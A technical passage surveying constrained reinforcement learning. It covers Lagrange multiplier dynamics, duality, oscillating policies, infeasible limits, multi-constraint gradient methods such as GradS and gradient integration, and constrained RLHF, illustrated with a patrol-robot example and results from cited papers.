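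In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained one such system, updating the policy every 200 steps of experience and the multipliers every 2,000. They updated the multipliers using only the latest 2,000 steps, since older data reflect the costs of policies the agent no longer follows. When they updated more often on older data, the multipliers overshot. They also trained a separate critic, a network that predicts a future total, for the reward and for each cost. A single critic for the reward minus the multiplier-weighted costs would have to relearn its predictions every time a multiplier changed.

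### The zero duality gap and its conditions

Dual descent solves the dual problem of finding the best multipliers. It relies on the absence of a duality gap, which the first section describes. Paternain and colleagues proved that there is no gap, even with continuous states and actions, if rewards are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible.

The proof considers how the best reward changes as the limits change. Suppose two policies are each best for a different set of limits. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that meets the average of the two sets of limits and earns the average of the two rewards. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, so each equal step in loosening a limit adds at most as much reward as the step before. A standard theorem rules out a duality gap if the problem is also strictly feasible.

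A neural network can represent only some policies. If it can match any policy to within ε, measured as the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state, the optimal value found with the network falls short of the true one by at most

(B₀ + B Σ λᵢ) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ bounds the reward at each step and B bounds the constrained quantities. With both bounds at 1, multipliers that add up to 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.3 out of a possible total of 100.

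The multipliers in this formula come from a slightly stricter problem, in which every limit is tightened by Bε/(1 − γ), or 0.1 in the example. If no policy meets the tightened limits, the multipliers are infinite and the bound gives no information. This can happen even when the original limits are feasible, if policies can only barely meet them.

Paternain and colleagues illustrated this on a grid where the short route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the policy step exactly, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy gradient step per round instead, it shrank more slowly. Policies that grouped many squares together left a larger gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned to reach the goal.

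They also bounded the number of rounds that dual descent needs. In the patrol example with minimums of 0.3, starting from zero multipliers with a step size of 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds to reach an accuracy of 0.01 plus an error that depends on the step size and on how well the learner solves each policy step. The bound applies only to the value of the dual problem, so it doesn't determine which policy the learner has when training stops.

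### Why correct multipliers can leave the wrong policy

The same four researchers took up that question two years later, in the paper that the patrol example comes from. As we saw in the first section, all policies tie at that example's correct multipliers, (1, 1). Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that such ties are common. At the correct multipliers, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and so is the solution to the constrained problem. If that solution has to randomise, at least two policies tie, and the deterministic one doesn't solve the constrained problem.

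During training, the tie makes the robot oscillate between zones. Suppose a patrol robot with minimums of 0.3 always finds the best zone for the current multipliers and picks the lower-numbered zone in a tie. With a step size of 0.1, it stays in zone 0 for 34 rounds while both multipliers rise to 1.02. It then spends a round in zone 1, which lowers that zone's multiplier to 0.95 and raises the other to 1.05, so it moves to zone 2. It then settles into a ten-round cycle, with four rounds in zone 0 and three in each of the others, and the multipliers stay between 0.94 and 1.06.

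Over the cycle, the robot divides its time among the zones in exactly the optimal shares, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). But in each round its policy keeps it in a single zone, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a robot that never leaves that zone. A smaller step size makes the multipliers swing less, but each round's policy still keeps the robot in one zone.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the favourable part of this result in a more general form. If the multiplier updates never stop and some policy is strictly feasible, the agent's actual behaviour meets every constraint in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

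### Updating the multipliers after deployment

Their remedy, state augmentation, continues updating the multipliers after training. The policy takes both the state and the current multipliers as input. During training, the learner samples many values of the multipliers and learns a good policy for each. During deployment, the multipliers start at zero. The agent follows the policy for the current multipliers for a fixed number of steps, then compares its recent totals with the requirements and updates the multipliers.

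Each multiplier then serves as a memory of its constraint. As long as it does not hit zero, it equals the step size times the agent's accumulated shortfall on that constraint. If a patrol robot has neglected zone 1, λ1 is high and the robot goes back there.

In the monitoring task that the patrol example simplifies, a state-augmented agent met the requirements on average while its policy switched back and forth. An ordinary primal-dual learner did the same over 400,000 rollouts, but much more slowly. One multiplier passed the switching point at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not change until about rollout 390,000 because the learner had to relearn its earlier behaviour. In the meantime, both the multiplier and the shortfall grew.

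In a harder test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a 10-by-10 square. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the trained agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. The requirements add up to only half the agent's time, so the test gives little evidence of how the method handles tight limits.

The method needs an agent that can measure its own costs after deployment, which is easy in a patrol task but harder when people have to judge the cost. Averaging all the policies from training would also recover the optimum. But averaging policies is different from averaging network weights, so with neural networks the designer would have to store every version.

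Some later methods track the accumulated cost instead of a multiplier. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), an earlier design by Sootla and colleagues gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent has used up its budget, to make violations almost impossible. The 2026 method instead uses a bounded penalty, equal to the change in a function of the accumulated cost. Over a run, these penalties add up to the difference between the function's first and last values, which makes it possible to bound both the lost reward and the violation. An infinite penalty would not help choose between policies when limits conflict, because every policy would eventually incur it.

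### Making the last policy converge

Other researchers have tried to make the final policy itself correct, a property called last-iterate convergence. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain the difficulty with a small example in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. One player chooses x to raise the product xy, the other chooses y to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they circle the solution and their distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

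Regularisation is one part of a remedy. It adds a small bonus for staying close to a fixed reference policy, which breaks the ties. In the patrol example, if the reference policy picks each zone with probability 1/3 and the bonus has a weight of 0.1, then the only best policy for multipliers of about 0.97 is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

The other ingredient is optimism. In each round the learner makes provisional updates of the policy and the multipliers, then returns to its starting point and makes the real updates using the provisional values. A simple version for the multipliers replaces the latest violation g with 2g − g′, where g′ is the previous one. If the violation has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, the learner acts as though it were 0.1, and so raises the multiplier less.

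Li and colleagues credit Ding and colleagues (2023) with earlier last-iterate guarantees for optimistic methods. Li and colleagues' own theorem covers any number of constraints and shows that the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per round. With neural networks, the policy gets only to within some distance of the solution, and that distance depends on the errors in each update. Both results assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, and the neural network result also assumes that the network can represent one.

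### Multipliers that never stop rising

Without a feasible policy there is no solution to converge to. If both patrol minimums are 0.6, then in each round the two multipliers together rise by at least

0.1 × (1.2 − p1 − p2) ≥ 0.02

whatever the robot does, because p1 + p2 cannot exceed 1. Starting from zero, their sum is therefore at least 20 after 1,000 rounds. For a robot that always picks the best zone, it is 21.7.

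The argument works for any set of conflicting constraints. If the multipliers are weighted by a Farkas certificate, the proof of infeasibility from the last section, their weighted sum rises by at least a fixed amount in every round, whatever method the policy step uses. The rise stops only if something else bounds the multipliers or if the limits change, as they do in resilient learning.

For the idealised patrol robot, the growing multipliers do no harm except by outweighing the reward. The robot alternates between zones 1 and 2, so its average shares are (0, 0.5, 0.5), the compromise with the smallest worst shortfall. Its choice depends only on how the multipliers compare with each other, so their overall size makes no difference. When the policy is a neural network, larger multipliers also make the policy updates larger.

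Roy and colleagues trained a simulated game character for 7.5 million steps under an impossible limit, never to touch the ground, and then for 2.5 million steps under a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the multiplier for the impossible limit kept rising, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed.

The impossible limit was meant to stand in for one that takes a long time to learn to satisfy. In practice, a steadily rising multiplier looks the same whether the limit is impossible or just slow to learn. A steady rise is therefore a good reason to check for a conflict, but only a proof of infeasibility can confirm one.

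Their remedy was to normalise the multipliers so that these and the weight on the reward add up to 1. Each constraint k has an underlying number zₖ, and its multiplier is

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

with a₀ a constant. The reward's weight λ₀ is whatever remains. On the same schedule of 10 million steps, the normalised multipliers and the critic's error stayed bounded.

### Five limits that work singly and fail together

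Normalising reduces the weight on the reward, and reduces it further as the number of constraints grows. If a₀ = 0 and a single constraint has zₖ = 3, the reward keeps about 5% of the weight. With five such constraints, it keeps 1%.

Roy and colleagues, working at the game company Ubisoft, tested five limits on a character that had to reach a goal in an arena. The character could spend at most 40% of its time off the ground, 10% looking away from a marker, and 1% each in lava, above a speed limit and below a minimum energy level. Because they stated each limit as a share of time, they didn't need a separate study to find sensible thresholds.

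They first trained with one limit at a time, for 3 million steps and with five random seeds per limit. The character met each limit and learned to reach the goal, though avoiding lava made the task noticeably harder. They then trained with all five limits at once for 10 million steps. The character learned to meet the limits but never to reach the goal.

The agent had settled into a trivial behaviour that satisfied the limits. To reach the goal as well, it would have had to break some limits while learning, and the reward had too little weight to make that worthwhile.

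Adding a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes, solved the problem. Failure at the task now raised that constraint's multiplier, and the trained character met all five limits and reached the goal. The requirements were therefore jointly feasible, and the earlier failure came from training.

The character rarely succeeds early in training, so a further version applied the success multiplier to the ordinary reward, which also gives credit for moving closer to the goal. The reward's weight became the larger of λ₀ and the success multiplier. This version learned much faster. It also worked on a far larger map with buildings and mountains, where the character had four behavioural limits and a success requirement of 80%. Training there took up to 50 million steps.

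Fixed weights did far worse in the same arena. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight and trained each combination for 3 million steps. With one limit, many of the seven runs gave good results. With two limits, only two of 49 runs did, and with three, none of 343 did. A finer grid might have found a good combination, but the 343 runs had already used over a billion steps.

A success constraint can conflict with the other constraints. In the patrol example with minimums of 0.3, requiring at least 40% of the time in zone 0 is compatible with the other rules, but requiring 50% is not. Before choosing the success level, the designer needs some idea of how well the task can be done within the limits.

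### How caps and step sizes settle a conflict

Clipping multipliers at a maximum is a simpler way to keep them bounded, but the cap must be high enough to enforce the constraints when they are feasible. If the patrol minimums are 0.3 and the cap is 0.5, zone 0 is always worth more than the others, so the robot never leaves it and breaks two limits it could have met. With a known strictly feasible policy, the bound from the first section gives a safe cap (2 in this example), but a designer who suspects a conflict has no such policy.

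When the constraints conflict, the multiplier caps determine which one is violated. With both minimums at 0.6, caps of 5 for zone 1 and 10 for zone 2 lead the robot to average shares of (0, 0.4, 0.6). It meets the zone 2 minimum, and the whole shortfall of 0.2 is in zone 1.

Step sizes can have the same effect without any caps. The robot keeps alternating between the zones only if both multipliers rise at the same rate, so the rule with the larger step size ends up with the smaller shortfall. Step sizes of 0.1 for zone 1 and 0.3 for zone 2 give average shares of (0, 0.45, 0.55), with shortfalls of 0.15 and 0.05. Changing the units of one cost has a similar effect.

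Someone who tuned these settings only to make training smooth would have ranked the two rules without knowing it. Normalising the multipliers doesn't avoid this. It keeps them small, but the weight on the reward still shrinks towards zero, and one or both rules must still fall short.

### Work in 2026 on steadier multipliers

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability to delay. The multiplier responds to past violations, so it is too low when the policy first becomes unsafe and too high after the policy has improved. An earlier remedy treats updating the multiplier as a control problem and responds to the current violation and its trend as well as to past violations. Zhang and colleagues object that this adds settings to tune, lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better than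 plain updates.

Their own problem has a very large number of constraints, because safety has to hold separately in every state. A neural network supplies the multiplier for each state, which makes the oscillation worse because an update for one state also changes the multipliers of others. The network can penalise safe states near a hazard, or stop penalising a dangerous state that the policy no longer visits.

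The method adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, so that the effective multiplier rises as soon as a constraint is violated. It also computes a target multiplier for each state and trains the multiplier network to match it, instead of adjusting the network's weights directly by gradient steps. The paper proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and that any policy the method converges to is feasible and optimal.

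In the patrol example, the quadratic penalty breaks the tie at multipliers of (1, 1) and leaves (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) as the only optimum. The penalty does not help when the minimums conflict. If both are 0.6 and the robot divides its time equally between them, each multiplier still rises by 0.1 times the penalty weight in every round.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that, for a policy with a known cost, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the cost is under budget and the maximum allowed value if it is over. A quadratic penalty on the multiplier smooths this jump, making the multiplier proportional to the excess cost.

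That leaves a bias, because a multiplier proportional to the violation is zero when the policy exactly meets its limit. The patrol robot needs multipliers of 1 to leave zone 0. If each multiplier is 10 times the shortfall, the multipliers equal 1 only while both zones stay 0.1 below their minimums.

Yu and colleagues compensate by adding a second average cost, which gives more weight to the runs with the highest penalized reward. The multiplier becomes positive once the sum of this average and the ordinary one exceeds the budget, which can happen when the policy has used only about half of the budget. A simple search finds the best multiplier in each round, so there is no multiplier step size to tune.

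The tests used simulated walking robots with a cost limit of 25. On the four-legged Ant, ordinary multipliers left the cost above the limit in 38.7% of logged updates, and the new method reduced this to 6.7% with nearly the same final reward. On the two-legged Walker2d, the figure fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. Starting the penalty early explains only part of the gain, since a version with a fixed early start still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant.

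The new multipliers changed more than the ordinary ones, by 0.087 per update on Ant compared with 0.0075. Smooth multipliers are therefore a poor sign of success, and a designer should look at the costs instead.

All these experiments had a single cost, with the multiplier capped at 10. With several costs, the search would have to find all the multipliers jointly. The theory also assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, and its bound on the violation loosens as that policy's margin shrinks.

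### Language models with several thresholds

The same problem arises in training language models, where the number of requirements can grow quickly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to a reference version. Developers may want separate scores for helpfulness, factual accuracy and harmlessness, each with its own threshold.

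In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used one Lagrange multiplier per reward model to keep each score within its useful range. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and beyond some score, further gains go with worse answers. They found that this point depends on how the reward models correlate. A threshold that suits one reward model in isolation may therefore be wrong once several are in use, so thresholds set one at a time are not guaranteed to be sensible or feasible together.

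The optimistic method of Li and colleagues allows any number of thresholds but assumes that some policy clears them all by a common margin. They don't test this feasibility assumption, which is a strong one for a set of learned scores. A developer could look for such a policy by first training the model to maximise its smallest margin. Finding one would confirm the assumption, but a failed search wouldn't show whether the thresholds conflict or the training fell short.

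Their experiments are narrower than the theorem. In a toy problem with two possible answers and one limit, ordinary updates diverged and optimistic ones converged. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness with a single limit on harm, choosing step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version, which applied optimistic updates only to the multiplier and trained the policy with a standard method, scored better on both helpfulness and safety. These results support using the method to prevent oscillation under one limit, but they give no evidence about several competing limits.

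Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, compare the assumptions of earlier methods that handle a single cost. One method requires the optimal multiplier in advance, and its guarantee weakens without bound as the chosen multiplier moves away from the optimal one. Another assumes that the best policy under the learned cost model is truly feasible, which they call hard to verify. Their method learns the multiplier and trains two models, while most others need three. Like most work in this area, it limits the average cost instead of the cost of every answer, because the stricter limit is hard to train with.

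*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty weight instead of a learned multiplier. When the average cost exceeds its limit, the method subtracts the excess times this weight from the objective. If a feasible policy exists and rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, a weight of at least Rmax/ε keeps an optimal policy's violation at or below ε. In practice, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues use a moderate weight without calculating this bound. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, but its training also used a different cost model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

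When both minimums are 0.3, a fixed penalty of this kind on each, with a weight above 1, makes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) the patrol robot's only optimum. This works because the penalty gives no credit for time beyond a minimum, unlike the ordinary Lagrangian. When both minimums are 0.6, nothing diverges, and the penalty amounts to minimising the total weighted shortfall, which is one of the repairs in the last section.

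## Constraints that pull the policy in opposite directions during training

Even with steady multipliers, a learner must decide how to change its policy when several costs are too high at once. Each cost has a gradient, which shows how fast that cost rises as each policy parameter increases. A step against one cost's gradient lowers that cost but may raise another, because the gradients can point in different directions.

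### Conflicting, redundant and independent constraints

*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies pairs of constraints by the cosine of the angle between their cost gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two constraints are conflicting if the cosine is −σ or lower, redundant if it is κ or higher, and independent if it lies between −η and η. The designer chooses the thresholds σ, κ and η.

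The paper's example is a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In the traffic situation it shows, lane-keeping and collision avoidance are redundant because the same correction helps both, but lane-keeping and the minimum speed conflict.

"Redundant" has a weaker meaning here than in linear programming, where a constraint is redundant if the other constraints guarantee it. Two constraints can have parallel gradients even when the policy satisfies only one of them, so permanently deleting either would be unsafe.

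Redundant and conflicting constraints cause problems while the agent is learning, although Yao and colleagues note that simply averaging the constraint gradients should, in principle, still lead to the optimal policy. Redundant constraints penalise the same behaviour several times. With ordinary multiplier updates, the combined penalty weight of ten near-copies of one limit grows ten times as fast as that of a single copy, and the agent becomes too cautious. Conflicting constraints can trap the policy near its starting point, because whichever way it moves, some cost gradient pushes it back.

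### Gradient conflict with compatible limits

The cosine is computed at the current policy, so it can't show whether the rules are compatible. Suppose the patrol robot's policy gives each zone a score and picks zones with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, as neural network policies usually do. Raising the score of zone 1 then takes time from both other zones. If the robot spends shares (0.42, 0.29, 0.29) of its time in zones 0, 1 and 2, it narrowly misses the minimum of 0.3 for zones 1 and 2, and the cosine between the two cost gradients is −0.31. The gradients conflict, but the feasible policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is very close, and the robot can reach it by lowering the score of zone 0.

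Jointly infeasible constraints can have gradients that point in similar directions. Suppose zones 1 and 2 each require at least 0.6 of the robot's time, and the robot currently divides its time among zones 0, 1 and 2 as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The cosine between the two gradients is +0.32, because spending less time in zone 0 helps with both rules. If the robot splits its remaining time equally between zones 1 and 2, the cosine becomes negative only when each gets more than about 21% of the total. A designer who checked the gradients early in training would therefore see no sign of the conflict.

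The cosine also depends on how the policy is parameterized. If the parameters were p1 and p2 themselves, with zone 0 getting the remaining time, the two gradients would be at right angles for every policy, even though the rules and the robot would be the same.

For two constraints, some direction lowers both costs unless the gradients are exactly opposed. With three constraints, there can be no direction that lowers all three costs even when the angles between the gradients are much smaller. One example is the robot that must spend 40% of its time in each of three zones. When it splits its time equally, each pair of gradients has a cosine of only −0.5, but no step can increase all three shares because they add up to 1. A pairwise test with σ set at 0.6 would find no conflict.

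### Four ways to combine the cost gradients

Yao and colleagues write the policy update of many Lagrangian methods in one form. The learner moves in the direction

∇R − Σ wᵢ λᵢ ∇Cᵢ

where ∇ marks a gradient and wᵢ is an extra weight on constraint i. They compare four ways of choosing the weights:

- **Summing** gives every constraint a weight of 1.
- **Random choice** draws one constraint at random, gives it a weight of 1 and ignores the rest for that update.
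- **Most violated** gives a weight of 1 to the constraint whose cost exceeds its budget by the most.
- **Gradient shaping, or GradS,** filters out conflicting and redundant gradients, then draws one of those left.

Random choice adapts CRPO, a method without multipliers that Xu, Liang and Lan published in 2021. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) describes CRPO as improving the reward until the policy violates a limit, then switching to reducing the cost that exceeded it. CRPO can alternate between the two when a cost is close to its limit.

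If the most-violated rule compares raw excesses, its choice depends on units, just as the smallest total shortfall does.

### GradS on three gradients

Suppose a robot has a boundary it must not cross, an upper speed limit and a lower speed limit. Its policy has two parameters, all three multipliers are 1, and the cost gradients are (3, 4) for the boundary, (5, 0) for high speed and (−4, 3) for low speed. The cosine between the gradients is 0.6 for boundary and high speed, −0.8 for high and low speed, and 0 for boundary and low speed. GradS uses 0.5 for both σ and κ.

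1. It shuffles the constraints. Say the order is boundary, high speed, low speed.
2. It puts the boundary gradient in the candidate set.
3. It compares high speed with the boundary. The cosine of 0.6 is above κ, so it leaves high speed out.
4. It compares low speed with the boundary, the only gradient in the set. The cosine of 0 lies between −σ and κ, so low speed goes in.
5. It draws one of the two candidates at random and multiplies its gradient by 2/3, the share of constraints that passed the filter.

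If high speed comes first in the order, GradS uses only the high-speed gradient, with a weight of 1/3. Over all six orders, the average weights are 2/9 for the boundary, 2/9 for low speed and 1/9 for high speed.

Summing would have worked well here, because the three gradients add up to (4, 7) and a small step against that direction lowers all three costs. A step against the high-speed gradient alone raises the low-speed cost. GradS therefore does not look for a direction that suits every constraint. Yao and colleagues argue that its varied single-constraint steps help the agent explore and escape poor local optima.

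The filter also doesn't depend on which limits the policy is breaking. A limit with slack and a multiplier of zero can come first in the shuffle and keep out a violated one, and then that update does nothing about the violation. This shouldn't last, because the order is reshuffled every time.

For the same multipliers, random choice gives each of N constraints an average weight of 1/N, while GradS gives it at most that much: 1/N times the probability that the constraint passes the filter. So a heavier average penalty at given multipliers cannot explain GradS's better safety record in the experiments. The multipliers may have evolved differently, but comparing final rewards and costs doesn't isolate the reason.

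### A guarantee that weakens with every removal

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared length of the shaped cost gradient over T updates:

(C(θ₀) − C*) / (Tα) + G² (N_R + N_C) + αG²L / 2

C(θ₀) is the starting cost, C* is the lowest achievable cost, α is the learning rate, G is the assumed maximum length of a cost gradient, and L is a bound on how quickly that gradient changes. On average, GradS leaves out N_R constraints per update as redundant and N_C as conflicting.

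More training shrinks only the first term of the bound. In the three-gradient example, GradS leaves out 4/3 constraints on average, so the middle term is 4G²/3. This is larger than G², the theorem's assumed maximum for the squared length of each gradient. The bound is therefore informative only when GradS rarely removes constraints. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee that the policy meets its limits, since a policy stuck at a bad local optimum also has a small gradient.

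The theory also assumes that a feasible policy exists. Yao and colleagues call this assumption Slater's condition and use it to bound the multipliers. But bounding them requires a strictly feasible policy, and the patrol example with minimums of 0.5 has none.

### Robots with upper and lower speed limits

The main experiments used simulated Ball, Car and Drone robots that earn reward for following a circle. Three binary costs equaled 1 at each step when the robot was, respectively, outside the boundary, above the upper speed limit or below the lower one. Yao and colleagues tested each of the four update rules with Lagrangian versions of four standard learning algorithms (PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG), using five random seeds and 20 test episodes per result. They divided each cost by its budget and reported the largest ratio, so a value of 1 or less means the policy stayed within every budget.

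With all three costs, the averages over the four algorithms were as follows. Each cell gives the reward and then the worst normalised cost.

| Robot | GradS | Summing | Random choice | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |
| Drone | 551 / 1.01 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 |

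The reward of 696 for random choice on Ball is the average of the four individual results. The table in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the average as 503.8, which would be right only if the SAC reward were 85.29 instead of the printed 855.29, so either the average or the SAC reward must be a misprint. Whichever is correct, random choice earned the most reward, and its cost was almost three times the limit.

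Summing and the most-violated rule did badly on both reward and cost, so they did not simply trade reward for safety. A robot can avoid the boundary and stay under the upper speed limit by hardly moving, but it then breaks the lower speed limit. With SAC on Ball, summing gave a reward of 0.06 and a worst cost of 3.57, which is consistent with a robot that hardly moves. GradS with the same algorithm earned a reward of 253 at a cost of 0.14, so the three limits were compatible and the other rules failed in training.

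The advantage of GradS varied a lot between algorithms. With DDPG on the same robot, GradS earned a reward of 395 and summing earned 355, both at a cost of 1.04, and the standard deviation of the GradS reward was 71. An average cost below 1 also doesn't rule out a violation. GradS had an average cost of 0.72 on Car, but its cost with SAC was 1.18 ± 1.22.

Without the lower speed limit, the two remaining costs were mostly redundant. On Drone, GradS earned a reward of 367 and summing earned 230. Both had average costs below the limit, so summing had restricted the policy more than necessary. On Ball, the difference in reward was small, with 250 for GradS and 238 for summing, and GradS had a slightly higher cost, 1.10 against 1.03.

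Yao and colleagues also tested Point and Car robots on goal-reaching tasks, using only PPO. On Point with all three costs, GradS achieved a reward of 18.1 at a cost of 1.04, while summing achieved 7.3 at 0.85. On Car with only the two redundant costs, random choice had slightly higher reward and lower cost than GradS, but the differences were well within the variation between runs.

A further test on Ball added constraints with speed thresholds and boundary positions similar to those of the existing ones. Summing and the most-violated rule failed to find safe policies, random choice found rewarding but unsafe ones, and GradS performed about the same throughout. Because the filter removes near-copies like these, the test is good evidence that GradS copes with duplication but little evidence of how it would handle twenty different requirements. The filter may also have to compare every pair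 of constraints, or 190 comparisons per update for twenty constraints, and Yao and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation.

### Starting from a policy that breaks several limits

Trust-region methods let each update change the policy only slightly, because their estimates are reliable only near the current policy. Each update aims for the policy within that small region that earns the most reward while meeting every limit. If the initial policy breaks its limits badly, the region may contain no policy that meets them all, and this problem has to be solved before the method can optimize reward.

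For a single constraint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) gives a simple test based on a linear approximation of the cost. The excess cost divided by the length of its gradient is the distance from the current policy to the nearest policy that meets the limit. If the excess is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the distance is 0.5, so a region of radius 0.3 around the current policy contains no feasible policy. Unlike a Farkas certificate, this result covers only the neighbourhood of the current policy, and a feasible policy may exist further away.

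The usual remedy is to pick one violated constraint and reduce it, then pick another. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, instead look for one step that improves all the violated constraints together. They call this gradient integration. Write g for the change in the policy's parameters and Fₖ for the kth constrained quantity. The method solves

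minimise ½ gᵀHg subject to ∇Fₖ · g + cₖ ≤ 0 for every k

where the matrix H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour. In other words, it finds the smallest change that lowers each Fₖ by at least cₖ. For a violated constraint, cₖ is the excess plus a small safety margin ζ, capped at the largest reduction that any step inside the trust region could achieve for that constraint. The cap stops a cost measured in large units from dominating the step. For a constraint with slack, cₖ is negative, so its cost may rise but must stay ζ below the limit. If the solution lies outside the trust region, the method shortens the step to fit.

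Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two parameters, x₁ and x₂, and the constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0. Written as costs, the constraints have gradients (−1, 0) and (1, −2), and the cosine of the angle between these gradients is −0.45. The starting point (−2.5, −3) violates the constraints by 2.5 and 3.5, and each step has length at most 1. Both constraints hold at some points, such as (1, 1).

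Repairing only x₁ ≥ 0 moves the policy to (−1.5, −3), which lowers the violation of that constraint to 1.5 but raises the violation of x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0 from 3.5 to 4.5. Gradient integration gives the direction (1, 1.62), shortened to (0.53, 0.85), which lowers the two violations to about 1.97 and 2.32. It satisfies both constraints after four steps if the reward is ignored and the margin is very small. A learner that always takes a full step against the first violated constraint needs nine steps, because repairing x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0 undoes the repair of x₁ ≥ 0 two times.

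The theorem guarantees that gradient integration satisfies all the constraints in a finite number of steps if the trust region is small enough and some policy meets every limit by more than ζ. The constraints must also be convex functions of the policy's parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on a constraint's graph never passes below the graph. This holds in the two-parameter example, but there is no reason to expect it of a neural network. Kim and colleagues defend the assumption as common in work on multi-task learning. They also compare worst-case times and argue that handling all constraints together should be faster, but concede that this isn't proved, because the argument relies on certain quantities being normally distributed, and they are not.

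If the constraints cannot all be satisfied at once, the guarantee no longer holds, but the algorithm may keep running. For example, when both patrol minimums are 0.6 and the parameters are the zone scores, some small step increases both shares as long as the robot still spends time in zone 0. Gradient integration can keep finding such steps and moving time out of zone 0, but it can never meet both minimums because they add up to more than 1. A long recovery phase, like a multiplier that keeps rising, is therefore a reason to check whether the limits can be met together.

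### Results on walking robots

Kim and colleagues trained three simulated robots, the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie, to follow speed and turning commands. Each robot had to keep its body level, keep its centre of mass above a minimum height and put its feet down at set times. Their full method needed on average 1.93 times fewer steps to satisfy all three constraints than the next best method, and it earned the highest reward on every robot. A Lagrangian method failed to satisfy the constraints and earned the lowest reward.

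That factor reflects more than gradient integration, because the full method also estimates costs in a new way. Kim and colleagues ran a more informative ablation, in which they replaced only gradient integration with one-at-a-time repair. The robot then took longer to satisfy the constraints and trained less smoothly. The limits were compatible, because a walking robot can stay level, stay upright and keep time all at once.

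The computation grows with the square of the number of constraints, so going from three to thirty multiplies it by about 100. The method needs this computation only while the policy violates its constraints. If there are too many constraints, Kim and colleagues suggest using a random subset in each step, which would lose some of the benefit of considering them all.

### Conflicts between reward and cost

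Most newer methods deal with conflict between the reward and a cost rather than conflict among several costs. Gu and colleagues use projection, which removes from each update direction the part that opposes the other. For example, if the direction that raises reward is (1, 0) and the direction that lowers a cost is (−1, 1), their plain average is (0, 0.5), which gains no reward. Projection turns the two directions into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both reward and cost. If the two directions are exactly opposed, projection leaves nothing of either and the policy stops changing.

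Gu and colleagues set a band around each cost limit so that the learner doesn't switch abruptly between reducing cost and raising reward. The learner only reduces the cost when the cost is above the band, only raises the reward when the cost is below it, and does both when the cost is inside it. On simulated walking and standing tasks, this gave more reward and lower cost than CRPO.

Four methods from 2025 and 2026 refine the recovery from a single violated constraint, but none of them resolves conflicts between two costs. Agnihotri uses the reward gradient as well as the cost gradient in the recovery step, so that the repaired policy loses as little reward as possible. *CSPO* (2026) scales the correction down where the cost changes steeply, since a large step there would overshoot the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan,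 2026) adjusts the actions the agent tries while collecting data. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the conflict that arises when a policy is right at its cost limit.

### Handling several constraints in 2026

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any number of constraints. For each action the robot considers, its method ignores the constraints that the action already moves in the safe direction and corrects for the others. In many practical cases, this works only if the robot has no more constraints at their limits than independent ways to move. A robot with two motors may be unable to correct for three such constraints at once, even if it could easily correct for each one alone.

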